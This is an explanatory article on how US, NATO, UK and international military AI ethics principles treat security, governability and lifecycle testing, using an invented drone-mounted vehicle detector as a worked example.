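# Lifecycle security and governability in military AI ethics principles

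## The principles and who adopted them

Military AI ethics principles are short public statements of the qualities a defence ministry or an alliance expects of its artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the conduct it expects of the people who build and use them. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, adopted five such principles in February 2020. NATO followed with six in 2021 and the United Kingdom with five in 2022. Two demands, for security and for control, recur in these texts. A ministry should test and assure a system's protection against interference throughout its life, from first design to retirement. It should also be possible to detect and avoid unintended effects and to switch the system off.

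The principles cover weapons as well as software for personnel offices and supply depots. AI is also distinct from autonomy. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the 2019 proposals on which the American text is based, notes that some autonomous systems contain no AI. It adds that Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's existing rules on autonomy in weapons, covered neither AI as such nor AI outside weapons.

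### Principles, directives, standards and treaties

British policy shows how a principle differs from more binding kinds of text. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that helped draft the British principles, summarised them in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure" but does not specify how to achieve this.

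The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, is a directive that turns the goal into instructions for staff. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. For example, project teams must analyse AI-specific security risks as early as practicable. One such risk is data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

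Technical standards go into more engineering detail than ethics principles do. Defence Standard 00-055 sets out the British requirements for software safety, and a project can demonstrate compliance with it item by item. Treaties bind states in international law. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) cites Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Ethics principles do not change such duties, and lawyers review a new weapon whether or not it uses AI.

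In practice, "must" in JSP 936 is less binding than it sounds. In the cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The directive's existence is therefore weak evidence that any particular British system meets it.

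The principles do not list banned systems. The British ministry judges compliance by how a system does its task, and declines to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It accepts that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver ethically but thinks this unlikely. The Defense Innovation Board said more bluntly that it did not design its principles to restrict the department's capabilities.

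### Origins in the United States

The American principles followed a protest at Google, where some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, an early military programme that used AI to identify suspected militants. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, argued that the department's leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's talent, feared more resistance of this kind, and wanted to show that they were committed to using AI ethically. The board gave a different reason, writing that norms should be discussed early, "long before there has been an incident". Both motives may well have played a part.

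In July 2018, department leaders gave the task to the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee then chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company. Over 15 months, the board held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, whose participants ranged from retired four-star generals to human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It also received almost 200 pages of public comments. Members tried out the draft in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, where participants tested it against intelligence on possible uses of AI in war. The board approved its proposals unanimously on 31 October 2019 (US Department of Defense, *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines*, 2019).

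These were recommendations only, and the board did not speak for the department. Adoption came four months later, with a press briefing on 24 February 2020, the date in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The adopted principles, in paraphrase, are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
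- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests and assures its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
- Governable: each system fulfils its intended function, unintended consequences can be detected and avoided, and a system that misbehaves can be disengaged or deactivated.

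According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the five principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. They build on the Constitution, the law of war and Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces.

### NATO, the United Kingdom and other allies

For a while, the United States was the only country that had adopted ethics principles for military AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared American allies and found no other country that had done so. France and Australia had set out their views, Britain and Canada were beginning to, and Germany and the Netherlands were further behind.

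NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). It contains six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five closely match the American list, and NATO added lawfulness. In the strategy's summary, NATO calls the six a baseline for its members, some of which already had their own principles. A year later, NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put them into practice (NATO, 2022).

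NATO revised the strategy on 10 July 2024, partly because of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code (NATO, 2024). The revision kept the six principles and added plans for an alliance-wide testing and evaluation network. In its summary, NATO distinguishes narrow AI, built for a specific task, from multi-purpose models. The reliability principle depends on well-defined uses, so it suits narrow systems much better than general ones.

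The United Kingdom published five principles in June 2022, after 18 months of consultation with more than 100 experts: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. None is called governability, but the British text includes the means of human control under responsibility, so a comparison of headings alone would miss this. An ethics panel advises the ministry but cannot make decisions. JSP 936 followed in November 2024.

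### International declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of measures that states can endorse. The measures should apply at relevant stages throughout the life cycle of a military AI capability, according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration had 47 endorsing states in November 2023 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by the following March (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). They included Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but not China (Wang, South China Morning Post). The declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed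 scheme of regulation (CNAS, 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*). It led to working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each of the three summits so far has ended with a non-binding text. The counts of endorsing states for the first two come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from a school of international studies in Singapore, and the count for the latest comes from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

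| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The number of signatories in 2026 rose after the event. On the day, 35 of the 85 states present signed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The Spanish list includes Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. It omits India, Russia, Poland and the three Baltic states, although Poland and the Baltic states are NATO members and therefore parties to the alliance's own six principles.

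As far as is publicly known, China and the United States stayed out for different reasons. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to the 2024 text's language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American refusal is part of a wider policy change. The United States had supported an earlier UN resolution on military AI, but in October 2025 it voted against another, warning of "a global governance regime". A department strategy of January 2026 then set "any lawful use" as the only limit on how the armed forces use AI.

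The significance of losing both powers is debatable. RSIS treats endorsements as a measure of states' willingness to accept limits, and by that measure 2026 was a setback. It also notes that middle powers began the summits and could sustain them. Just Security is less hopeful about global norms because much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. For judging a particular system, though, the summit texts were always less useful than national principles and rules. A state that declines to endorse a summit text still has its own ministry's principles, and endorsement doesn't guarantee detailed rules at home.

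### The stages of the lifecycle

The American, NATO and British texts all refer to a system's lifecycle, meaning every stage from concept, data and design through testing, fielding and updates to retirement. This section illustrates the stages with an invented example, a drone-mounted vehicle detector that marks vehicles in surveillance video for an analyst on the ground. The order below broadly follows JSP 936, although the UK Ministry of Defence does not require any particular lifecycle model.

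At the concept stage, the team confirms that AI is the right solution, then plans the later stages, including how it will monitor performance in service and replace obsolete parts. Next it writes requirements for what the hypothetical detector has to find and in what terrain, weather and light. With ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They can't do this with machine learning, because the detector learns its behaviour from examples. Instead, the team has to show that the training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement. At this point the team also looks for new hazards that AI introduces.

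Data and design come next. The British directive requires separate data for training the model, testing it during development, and verification by an independent team. Rare vehicles may need to appear more often in the training images than they do in the world, or the detector will not learn to recognise them. Developers choose an algorithm, train the model on the data, and record its assumptions and known weaknesses for later users.

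Testing then has two parts. Verification checks whether the detector meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the analyst's actual needs. A detector that marks every vehicle correctly but too late to be useful could pass verification and fail validation. After testing, the ministry approves the detector for a stated task, with stated users and conditions.

Once the drone is in service, its operators monitor the detector's performance and its surroundings, since a unit that moves from desert to snow may have left the approved conditions even if the software hasn't changed. New images from these flights are often used to build the next version, so the work returns to the data stage. Each update needs tests of old abilities as well as new ones, because a model can lose earlier skills when it learns new material, a problem engineers call "catastrophic forgetting."

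A model may still need protection after it is retired. Under the British directive, a model trained on classified data carries at least the same classification as that data, so a copy of the detector on an old hard drive would still be classified after all the drones had been scrapped.

### Safety, security, reliability and governability

Safety means avoiding unintended harm, whether or not an adversary is involved. If low sun causes the hypothetical detector to mark a farm tractor as a military truck and someone is harmed as a result, that is a safety failure. Security means protecting data, model, software and hardware from deliberate interference or theft. An enemy might paint a pattern on a truck so that the detector misses it. This is an evasion attack, in which a change to the input causes a trained model to make a mistake. Safety and security overlap because poisoned training data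 can cause unsafe behaviour long after the attack.

In the American and NATO texts, the reliability principle requires that a system have defined uses and that its owner test and assure it within them. This is broader than the everyday sense of a machine that seldom breaks down, and it includes the security requirement. Assurance means documented evidence and argument that the system meets its requirements. Good results from a demonstration flight would not be enough if nobody had recorded the conditions.

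Governability covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system when things still go wrong. Disengaging the hypothetical detector means taking it off the live video while it stays powered, and deactivating it means shutting it down or withdrawing it from service. A detector could be highly reliable, performing well in every test, and still be ungovernable if the analyst had no way to remove its marks from the screen.

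Unintended behaviour is something the system does that its designers or users did not intend, such as marking shadows as vehicles. An unintended consequence is an effect in the world, and it can occur even when the system works exactly as specified. For example, if a detector marks vehicles accurately, analysts may come to trust it and stop looking at the unmarked parts of the picture, so they miss people on foot. The UK Ministry of Defence lists side-effects on human behaviour among the main challenges of adopting AI, and testing the software alone would not reveal them.

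## What the security and governability clauses require

The American reliability and governability principles are one sentence each, but each sentence contains several requirements. A programme can meet some and fail others, so an assessor has to check each requirement separately. NATO, Britain and the states behind the Political Declaration word the same ideas differently, and some of the differences affect what an assessor could insist on. For weapons, a binding American directive supplies much of the detail missing from the principles, although it is now under revision.

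### The American clauses, demand by demand

The reliability principle, as adopted by the US Department of Defense, starts with "explicit, well-defined uses". For the invented vehicle detector, that would mean a written statement of its task, users and conditions, such as marking vehicles for a trained analyst on daylight flights over desert. The statement has to be precise enough for a reader to tell whether it covers a particular flight. "Supporting surveillance" would be explicit but hardly well-defined, since it would cover almost any flight.

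The department then has to test and assure safety, security and effectiveness, each with its own evidence. Suppose the invented detector finds 95 per cent of the vehicles in a trial. That is good evidence of effectiveness, but weak evidence of security if nobody tried to fool the detector with painted patterns, and weak evidence of safety if nobody examined what would happen after it marked an ambulance as a military truck. For assurance, the assessor would also look for a written argument that the results are good enough for the defined use.

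Testing applies "within those defined uses", so a detector meant for the desert doesn't have to be tested over snow. If the use changes, old results lose much of their value. This limit is a problem for security, because an adversary may try to push the system outside the approved conditions. Testing also applies across the whole lifecycle, so a single acceptance test before fielding is not enough. The principle doesn't specify a pass mark, an interval between tests or who should carry them out.

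The governability principle first says that the system should do what its designers built it to do, which overlaps with effectiveness. It should also be possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences. For the invented detector, detecting them would mean that a person or another system has to monitor both its marks and their effect on the analyst. Avoiding them is harder to test, because a test plan can't cover problems that nobody foresaw. An assessor can check only that the team looked for the likely problems and has some way to deal with the rest.

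The ability to disengage or deactivate a system is the easiest requirement to check. In the hypothetical example, the assessor asks the analyst to take the detector off the live video and checks whether its marks disappear. Because the principle says disengage "or" deactivate, a system that can shut down completely but cannot pause would satisfy it.

### How the allied wordings differ

The table paraphrases the four texts. The British entries come from three principles (reliability, responsibility, and bias and harm mitigation), because the UK Ministry of Defence has no governability principle.

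| Demand | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 | Political Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Explicit, well-defined uses | Explicit, well-defined use cases | Intended design and deployment criteria | Explicit, well-defined uses |
| Qualities to test | Safety, security, effectiveness | Safety, security, robustness | Performance within acceptable limits, robustness, security | Safety, security, effectiveness |
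| Timing | Entire lifecycle | Entire lifecycle, including through NATO or national certification | Regular review, especially when a system learns or enters a new context | Entire lifecycle, with a check for degraded safety features in self-learning systems |
| Unintended effects | Detect and avoid | Detect and avoid | Reduce the risk of unintended bias or harm | Detect and avoid, as an example of a safeguard |
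| Stopping | Disengage or deactivate | Take steps such as disengaging or deactivating | Clearly defined means of human control | Respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating |
| Human role in these clauses | None stated | Appropriate human-machine interaction | Human control throughout the lifecycle | None stated |

The verbs differ in force. The American and NATO principles use "will", the British principles use "must", and the Declaration uses "should" for the actions of states.

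NATO's principles call for testing robustness, while the American principles call for testing effectiveness. An effective detector works in the approved conditions, and a robust one keeps working when conditions get worse, for example when dust covers the lens. A system can have one quality without the other, so an ally that reused American test results in a NATO assessment might still need to test for robustness. NATO's principles also refer to certification procedures, so an assessor can ask for a specific document.

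The phrase "entire life cycle" gives a project team little idea of when to test a system again. The UK Ministry of Defence's wording is more useful because it calls for reassessment when the system has learned something new or its users have started using it in a new setting.

Under the Declaration, states should also make sure, through processes such as monitoring, that systems that keep learning or updating in service have not lost critical safety features or had them degrade. If the invented detector retrains every week on new video, it might get better at finding trucks but lose its ability to recognise a red cross on a vehicle's roof, and its overall score could still rise. A check on that specific safety feature would find the loss, which a general test of effectiveness could miss. The Declaration's wording is almost the same as that of Directive 3000.09, whose current version took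 effect a few weeks before the United States launched the Declaration, so American drafters probably carried it over.

NATO's "such as" gives commanders more choice about stopping a system. They could narrow the area in which it operates, or return some decisions to a person, without switching anything off. This is sensible for a defensive system in the middle of an attack, when a shutdown might be the most dangerous option. The Declaration is looser still, because it gives both detection and deactivation as examples of safeguards, so a state could choose others and still act consistently with the text.

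The British text is the firmest of the four on human control, though it does not specifically require an off switch. NATO's "appropriate human-machine interaction" is weaker, since a clear status display might satisfy it.

### From the Board's draft to the adopted text

The Defense Innovation Board had proposed a more specific governability principle in October 2019. As Military Times reported, the Board called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". When the department adopted the principle four months later, it removed "human or automated" and "escalatory or other". It also broadened unintended "harm or disruption" to unintended "consequences".

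The phrase "human or automated" was a compromise. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the Board debated in public whether people should be able to turn off an AI weapon after activating it. The difficulty was that a weapon slow enough for a person to interrupt might be too slow to be worth having. The Board concluded that an off switch was necessary but might have to be automatic, since people could not supervise every action of such systems.

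The word "escalatory" reflected another worry of the Board's, that a weapon using machine learning might attack targets the military had not approved and so widen a conflict. The Board modelled its safeguards on the circuit breakers that halt trading on American stock exchanges. According to Brookings, the military equivalents included limits on the type or amount of force a system could use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and several layers of authorisation. Most of these measures limit the damage before anyone needs to switch the system off.

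Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center at the time, attributed most of the changes to lawyers who wanted language appropriate to the department. He said the final text kept the "spirit and intent" of the Board's proposals and went further in one place, by extending the traceability principle from "technical experts" to all "relevant personnel". Military Times warned that some of the changes, such as the one concerning the off switch, could be contentious among people concerned about military AI.

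Losing the Board's wording matters less than it seems. A system with only an automatic cut-out would also have passed under the Board's "human or automated", and "escalatory or other" already covered every kind of unintended behaviour. Even so, the draft would have prompted a programme to state which kind of stop it had, and an assessor to ask about escalation. Shanahan explains who edited the text but not why these words were unsuitable.

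### What the final wording leaves open

The American principle is unclear about who does the detecting. As worded, the AI capabilities themselves possess "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". On a literal reading, the invented vehicle detector would need software to detect when its own marks are misleading the analyst, which would be difficult to build into such a system. On a more practical reading, the people and procedures around the detector share the job. NATO's wording, under which systems "allow for" detection, fits that reading better.

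The principle sets no time limit either. An analyst who takes a minute to remove bad marks from the screen may do no harm, but an automatic gun defending a ship could fire many times in that minute. The principle covers both cases, so each programme has to set its own limit, and an assessor can only judge whether that limit is reasonable for the defined use.

The governability clause does not require that a human be able to stop the system, since an automatic cut-out would satisfy it. The separate responsibility principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but a commander could arguably meet that requirement by thinking carefully before launch.

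The hardest case is a system that works as specified and still causes harm, as when the hypothetical detector's accurate marks lead analysts to neglect the rest of the picture. The duty to detect and avoid unintended consequences applies to this harm, but the duty to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior" doesn't quite cover it, because the detector behaved as intended.

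This gap hardly matters for the equipment, since an off switch works whatever the reason for pressing it, but it matters more for written procedures. If a unit's instructions allowed it to withdraw the detector only after a malfunction, the unit would comply with the wording but might leave a harmful system running. The principle does not cover harm that commanders foresee and accept, which they have to judge under the law of war.

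### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Much American policy on responsible AI has modest legal status. For example, Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told KJZZ that the Defense Department's 2021 tenets for carrying out the principles were a memo and "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

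Directive 3000.09 has more force. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to every part of the department. It reproduces all five ethical principles and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

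The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the hypothetical detector on an unarmed surveillance drone. It would cover the same software on an armed drone if the software pointed out targets to the operator, because it would then be part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Even this definition might not cover the hypothetical detector, which only marks vehicles and leaves every decision to an analyst.

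For the weapons it covers, the directive specifies several points that the principles leave open. Testing must be realistic, both during development and in operational conditions, and must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing the weapon in action, so testing against a fixed list of known attacks is not enough. Testers must also run repeated cyber tests, analyse unanticipated behaviour, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data.

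A weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, the weapon itself must detect this and either end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions, and an interface that shows its status.

This falls short of a general requirement that a human be able to halt an attack. The department defines a class of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase is the closest any of these texts comes to a time limit. But the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

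The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against equipment such as incoming missiles. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

The directive addresses security partly by requiring weapons to resist interference by "unauthorized parties". Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the potential consequences of outside interference or of a weapon striking the wrong target. The directive's definition of failure lists enemy cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming and decoys alongside human error and faulty code. An assessor using this definition could investigate a failure without first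 deciding whether it was a matter of safety or security.

Before fielding, the three officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use, and check for evidence that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires further testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can take a weapon outside its earlier approval, and it then needs a new senior review. This review requirement gives the idea of a defined use practical consequences that it lacks in the ethical principle alone.

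The directive also partly covers weapons that work as specified and still do harm. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. This definition depends on what the weapon hit, whether or not it malfunctioned. But minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

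Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the department applies these requirements. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about specific weapons or the review process. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for autonomous weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

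### The revision of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a broad order on AI in defence and intelligence. He gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that.

No public report of an updated directive had appeared by early October. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it. The second seems less likely, since the department published the 2023 version, but there is no firm evidence either way. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 version is still current.

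The president's instructions give the department a lot of discretion. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum doesn't require the department to keep or drop the rule on terminating engagements, the senior reviews or the five ethical principles. A rewrite could weaken the principles most. If the department removed them from the directive, the 2020 text would still stand, but the directive would no longer require AI in weapons to follow it.

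Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American forces. In a letter to the department, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also raised a security problem that the ethical principles don't mention. A foreign adversary would have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons into causing an accident, because the host country could respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace. If he is right, adversarial testing should cover attempts to make a weapon misfire as well as attempts to evade or disable it.

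Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for tightening the existing definitions rather than replacing them. This is less ambitious than the CSIS proposal to bring targeting software into the definition. The choice matters to an assessor because a narrow update would leave much military AI under the ethical principles alone, while a broader one would extend binding test requirements to software used only in command posts.

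### Assurance in the June 2026 memorandum

The memorandum also replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. The new memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, which contains the privacy provisions. The assurance pillar requires the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. They must also rigorously test their systems to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

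The White House definitions differ from the 2020 principles. They define reliability more narrowly, as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", so an assessor could ask how the invented desert vehicle detector performs in snow, which the 2020 principle does not require anyone to test. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which seems to suit general-purpose language models better than vehicle detectors.

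Controllability, the closest equivalent to governability, means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This covers the hypothetical detector that marks vehicles accurately but distracts its analysts, because corrective action no longer depends on unintended behaviour. But the remedy is vaguer than in 2020. The definition does not mention disengaging or deactivating a system, or require that a human be able to intervene.

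The most concrete provision is the memorandum's requirement that agencies ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the company behind the invented detector discovered a dangerous fault, it could not shut the product down remotely without first persuading the government to act. The rule protects a unit from losing a tool during a mission, but it also removes one quick way of stopping a faulty system. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

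The memorandum covers the lifecycle less consistently than the principle does. It defines AI security as protection "from design through deployment", which, read strictly, excludes later updates and retirement. Elsewhere, it calls for test methods that also cover the "sustainment" of high-security systems, meaning their upkeep in service. It defines AI incident response to include recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but none of its operative sections uses the term. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may use it.

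Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious attitude after a period of relatively few restrictions on technology firms. DefenseScoop focused more on the reversal of several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also notes that the president revoked certain earlier restrictions. The two readings are compatible, because the memorandum gives the government more control over its suppliers while the end of the Biden policy removes some of the limits on the government itself.

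Much of the practical effect depends on documents that officials had to prepare within 120 days, by 3 October. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices for all national security bodies. Another is a standard set of methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Both go to White House officials for review before publication. The test methods may be classified, and the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate", so an assessor outside government may never see the standard that a system had to meet.

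## Defining the permitted use and testing against it

The test methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 may stay classified, but several older procedures are public and show how a programme can turn a one-sentence principle into requirements and evidence. In outline, a team writes down the permitted use, lists what could go wrong, names the people responsible, sets pass marks, runs the tests and records the case for approval. It also has to decide which later changes would make the results out of date.

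### The published procedures

In March 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that awards prototype contracts to technology companies, began applying the principles to its own projects. A separate body, the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed them. In November 2021 the unit published worksheets of questions for the planning, development and deployment of a system. According to the unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* (RAI stands for responsible AI), suppliers, military partners and programme managers must all address the questions. One question, MeriTalk reported, is who the technology might harm and how. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action". People must answer the questions, but a question alone doesn't set a standard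 for an adequate answer.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) based its Responsible AI Toolkit partly on those worksheets. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes the toolkit as a "Minimum Viable Product", a first usable version. The toolkit contains questions for each stage of a project, a guide to risks, a list of more than 70 software tools and a matrix showing which role should answer which question. Teams can tailor it to show only what applies to them. This saves work but could also hide an inconvenient question, so an assessor should find out what a team left out and why.

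The second part of the British directive JSP 936 is an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. Britain's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

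The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper for EU defence ministries and industry. The agency offers it as "food for thought", so it is not binding. Several of its authors work for arms manufacturers such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, which would have to pass the tests it discusses. It contains more engineering detail than the American toolkit and deals more directly with rapid updates than JSP 936.

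| | US toolkit | JSP 936 | European white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Questions and templates that teams can tailor | Compulsory and recommended actions | Proposals for discussion |
| Defined use | Limits of intended use, in terms that users understand | Approved operating context, with measures to keep the system within bounds | Operating conditions, refined into technical requirements |
| Responsible people | Senior owners of the ethical, legal and safety risks | A senior officer in each major defence organisation, and higher approval for higher risk | Stakeholders who decide whether to accept the remaining risk |
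| Pass marks | Benchmarks of success and failure for every requirement | Targets, with confidence in proportion to the risk of failure | A measure for each risk |
| After a change | Update the reviews if the field of application changes | Test old and new behaviour after each update | Find a quicker way to approve small updates |

In all three, the project team has to supply the actual numbers. Two programmes could follow the same procedure and set very different standards.

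### Writing the defined use

In a fuller version of the example, the invented vehicle detector flags military vehicles in images from a surveillance drone and passes their coordinates to a planning tool. An operator can cancel any flag.

| Item | Invented specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag military trucks and armoured vehicles in live video from one type of drone |
| Output | A mark on the operator's screen, and coordinates for a tool that plans further surveillance flights |
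| Operator | A trained analyst, who can cancel a mark and so withdraw its coordinates from the planning tool |
| Conditions | Open country in clear daylight, dusk, snow, rain or blowing dust, from below 2,000 metres |
| Excluded uses | Night flights, towns, identifying people, choosing targets for weapons |
| Pass marks, for each condition | Fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles flagged as military, and fewer than 10 per cent of military vehicles missed |

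CDAO wants requirements to cover every situation the team expects, stated first in operational terms, then as functions, and finally as technical specifications. "Find trucks at dusk" might become a function for detecting vehicles in low light, and then a minimum camera sensitivity and an acceptable error rate.

The exclusions specify when the operator should stop relying on the marks, but people forget what they read in manuals. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires measures that keep a system's behaviour within limits, which may be of place, time or function. For example, the hypothetical detector could stop producing marks after dark or when the drone climbs above 2,000 metres.

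*The UK's AI Principles*, a page from the same British training tool, describes reliable AI as performing as intended "in all circumstances", which no programme could demonstrate. JSP 936 is more realistic because it accepts that AI can't be expected to be reliable outside its operating context and will sometimes make errors inside it.

Writing the definition may also show that AI is the wrong choice. CDAO asks teams whether a tool without AI could do the same job. Under JSP 936, a team using AI in a system with major or higher risk should record why it preferred AI to existing technology. The ministry must not adopt AI whose behaviour is too hard to assure for the risk involved.

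### Hazards and the people who own them

A team using CDAO's toolkit records each hazard as a "Statement of Concern", a sentence or two with an estimate of likelihood and impact. One for the invented detector might read: "At dusk, the detector may flag farm machinery as military trucks." The team then proposes a remedy and a way to measure whether it works.

The European Defence Agency wants the risk assessment finished before the critical design review, the meeting at which a programme examines the detailed design. At that stage, engineers can still change the camera or add a warning to the operator's screen. Later, they may only be able to add a paragraph to the manual. The agency also wants each risk tied to a measure that addresses it, so that testers can check the measure and the people in charge can decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

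Some hazards appear only when systems are connected, and JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that spread from one system to another. Suppose the hypothetical detector wrongly flags a tractor and the planning tool sends a second drone to look at it. If that drone carries the same software, it will probably make the same mistake, and the planners will see two reports that seem to confirm each other.

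American teams name senior owners for the ethical, legal and safety risks. In Britain, each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the risk rating of a use determines who must approve it. The organisation itself can approve a use rated minor or moderate. A use rated major goes to a defence-wide committee, and one rated critical goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

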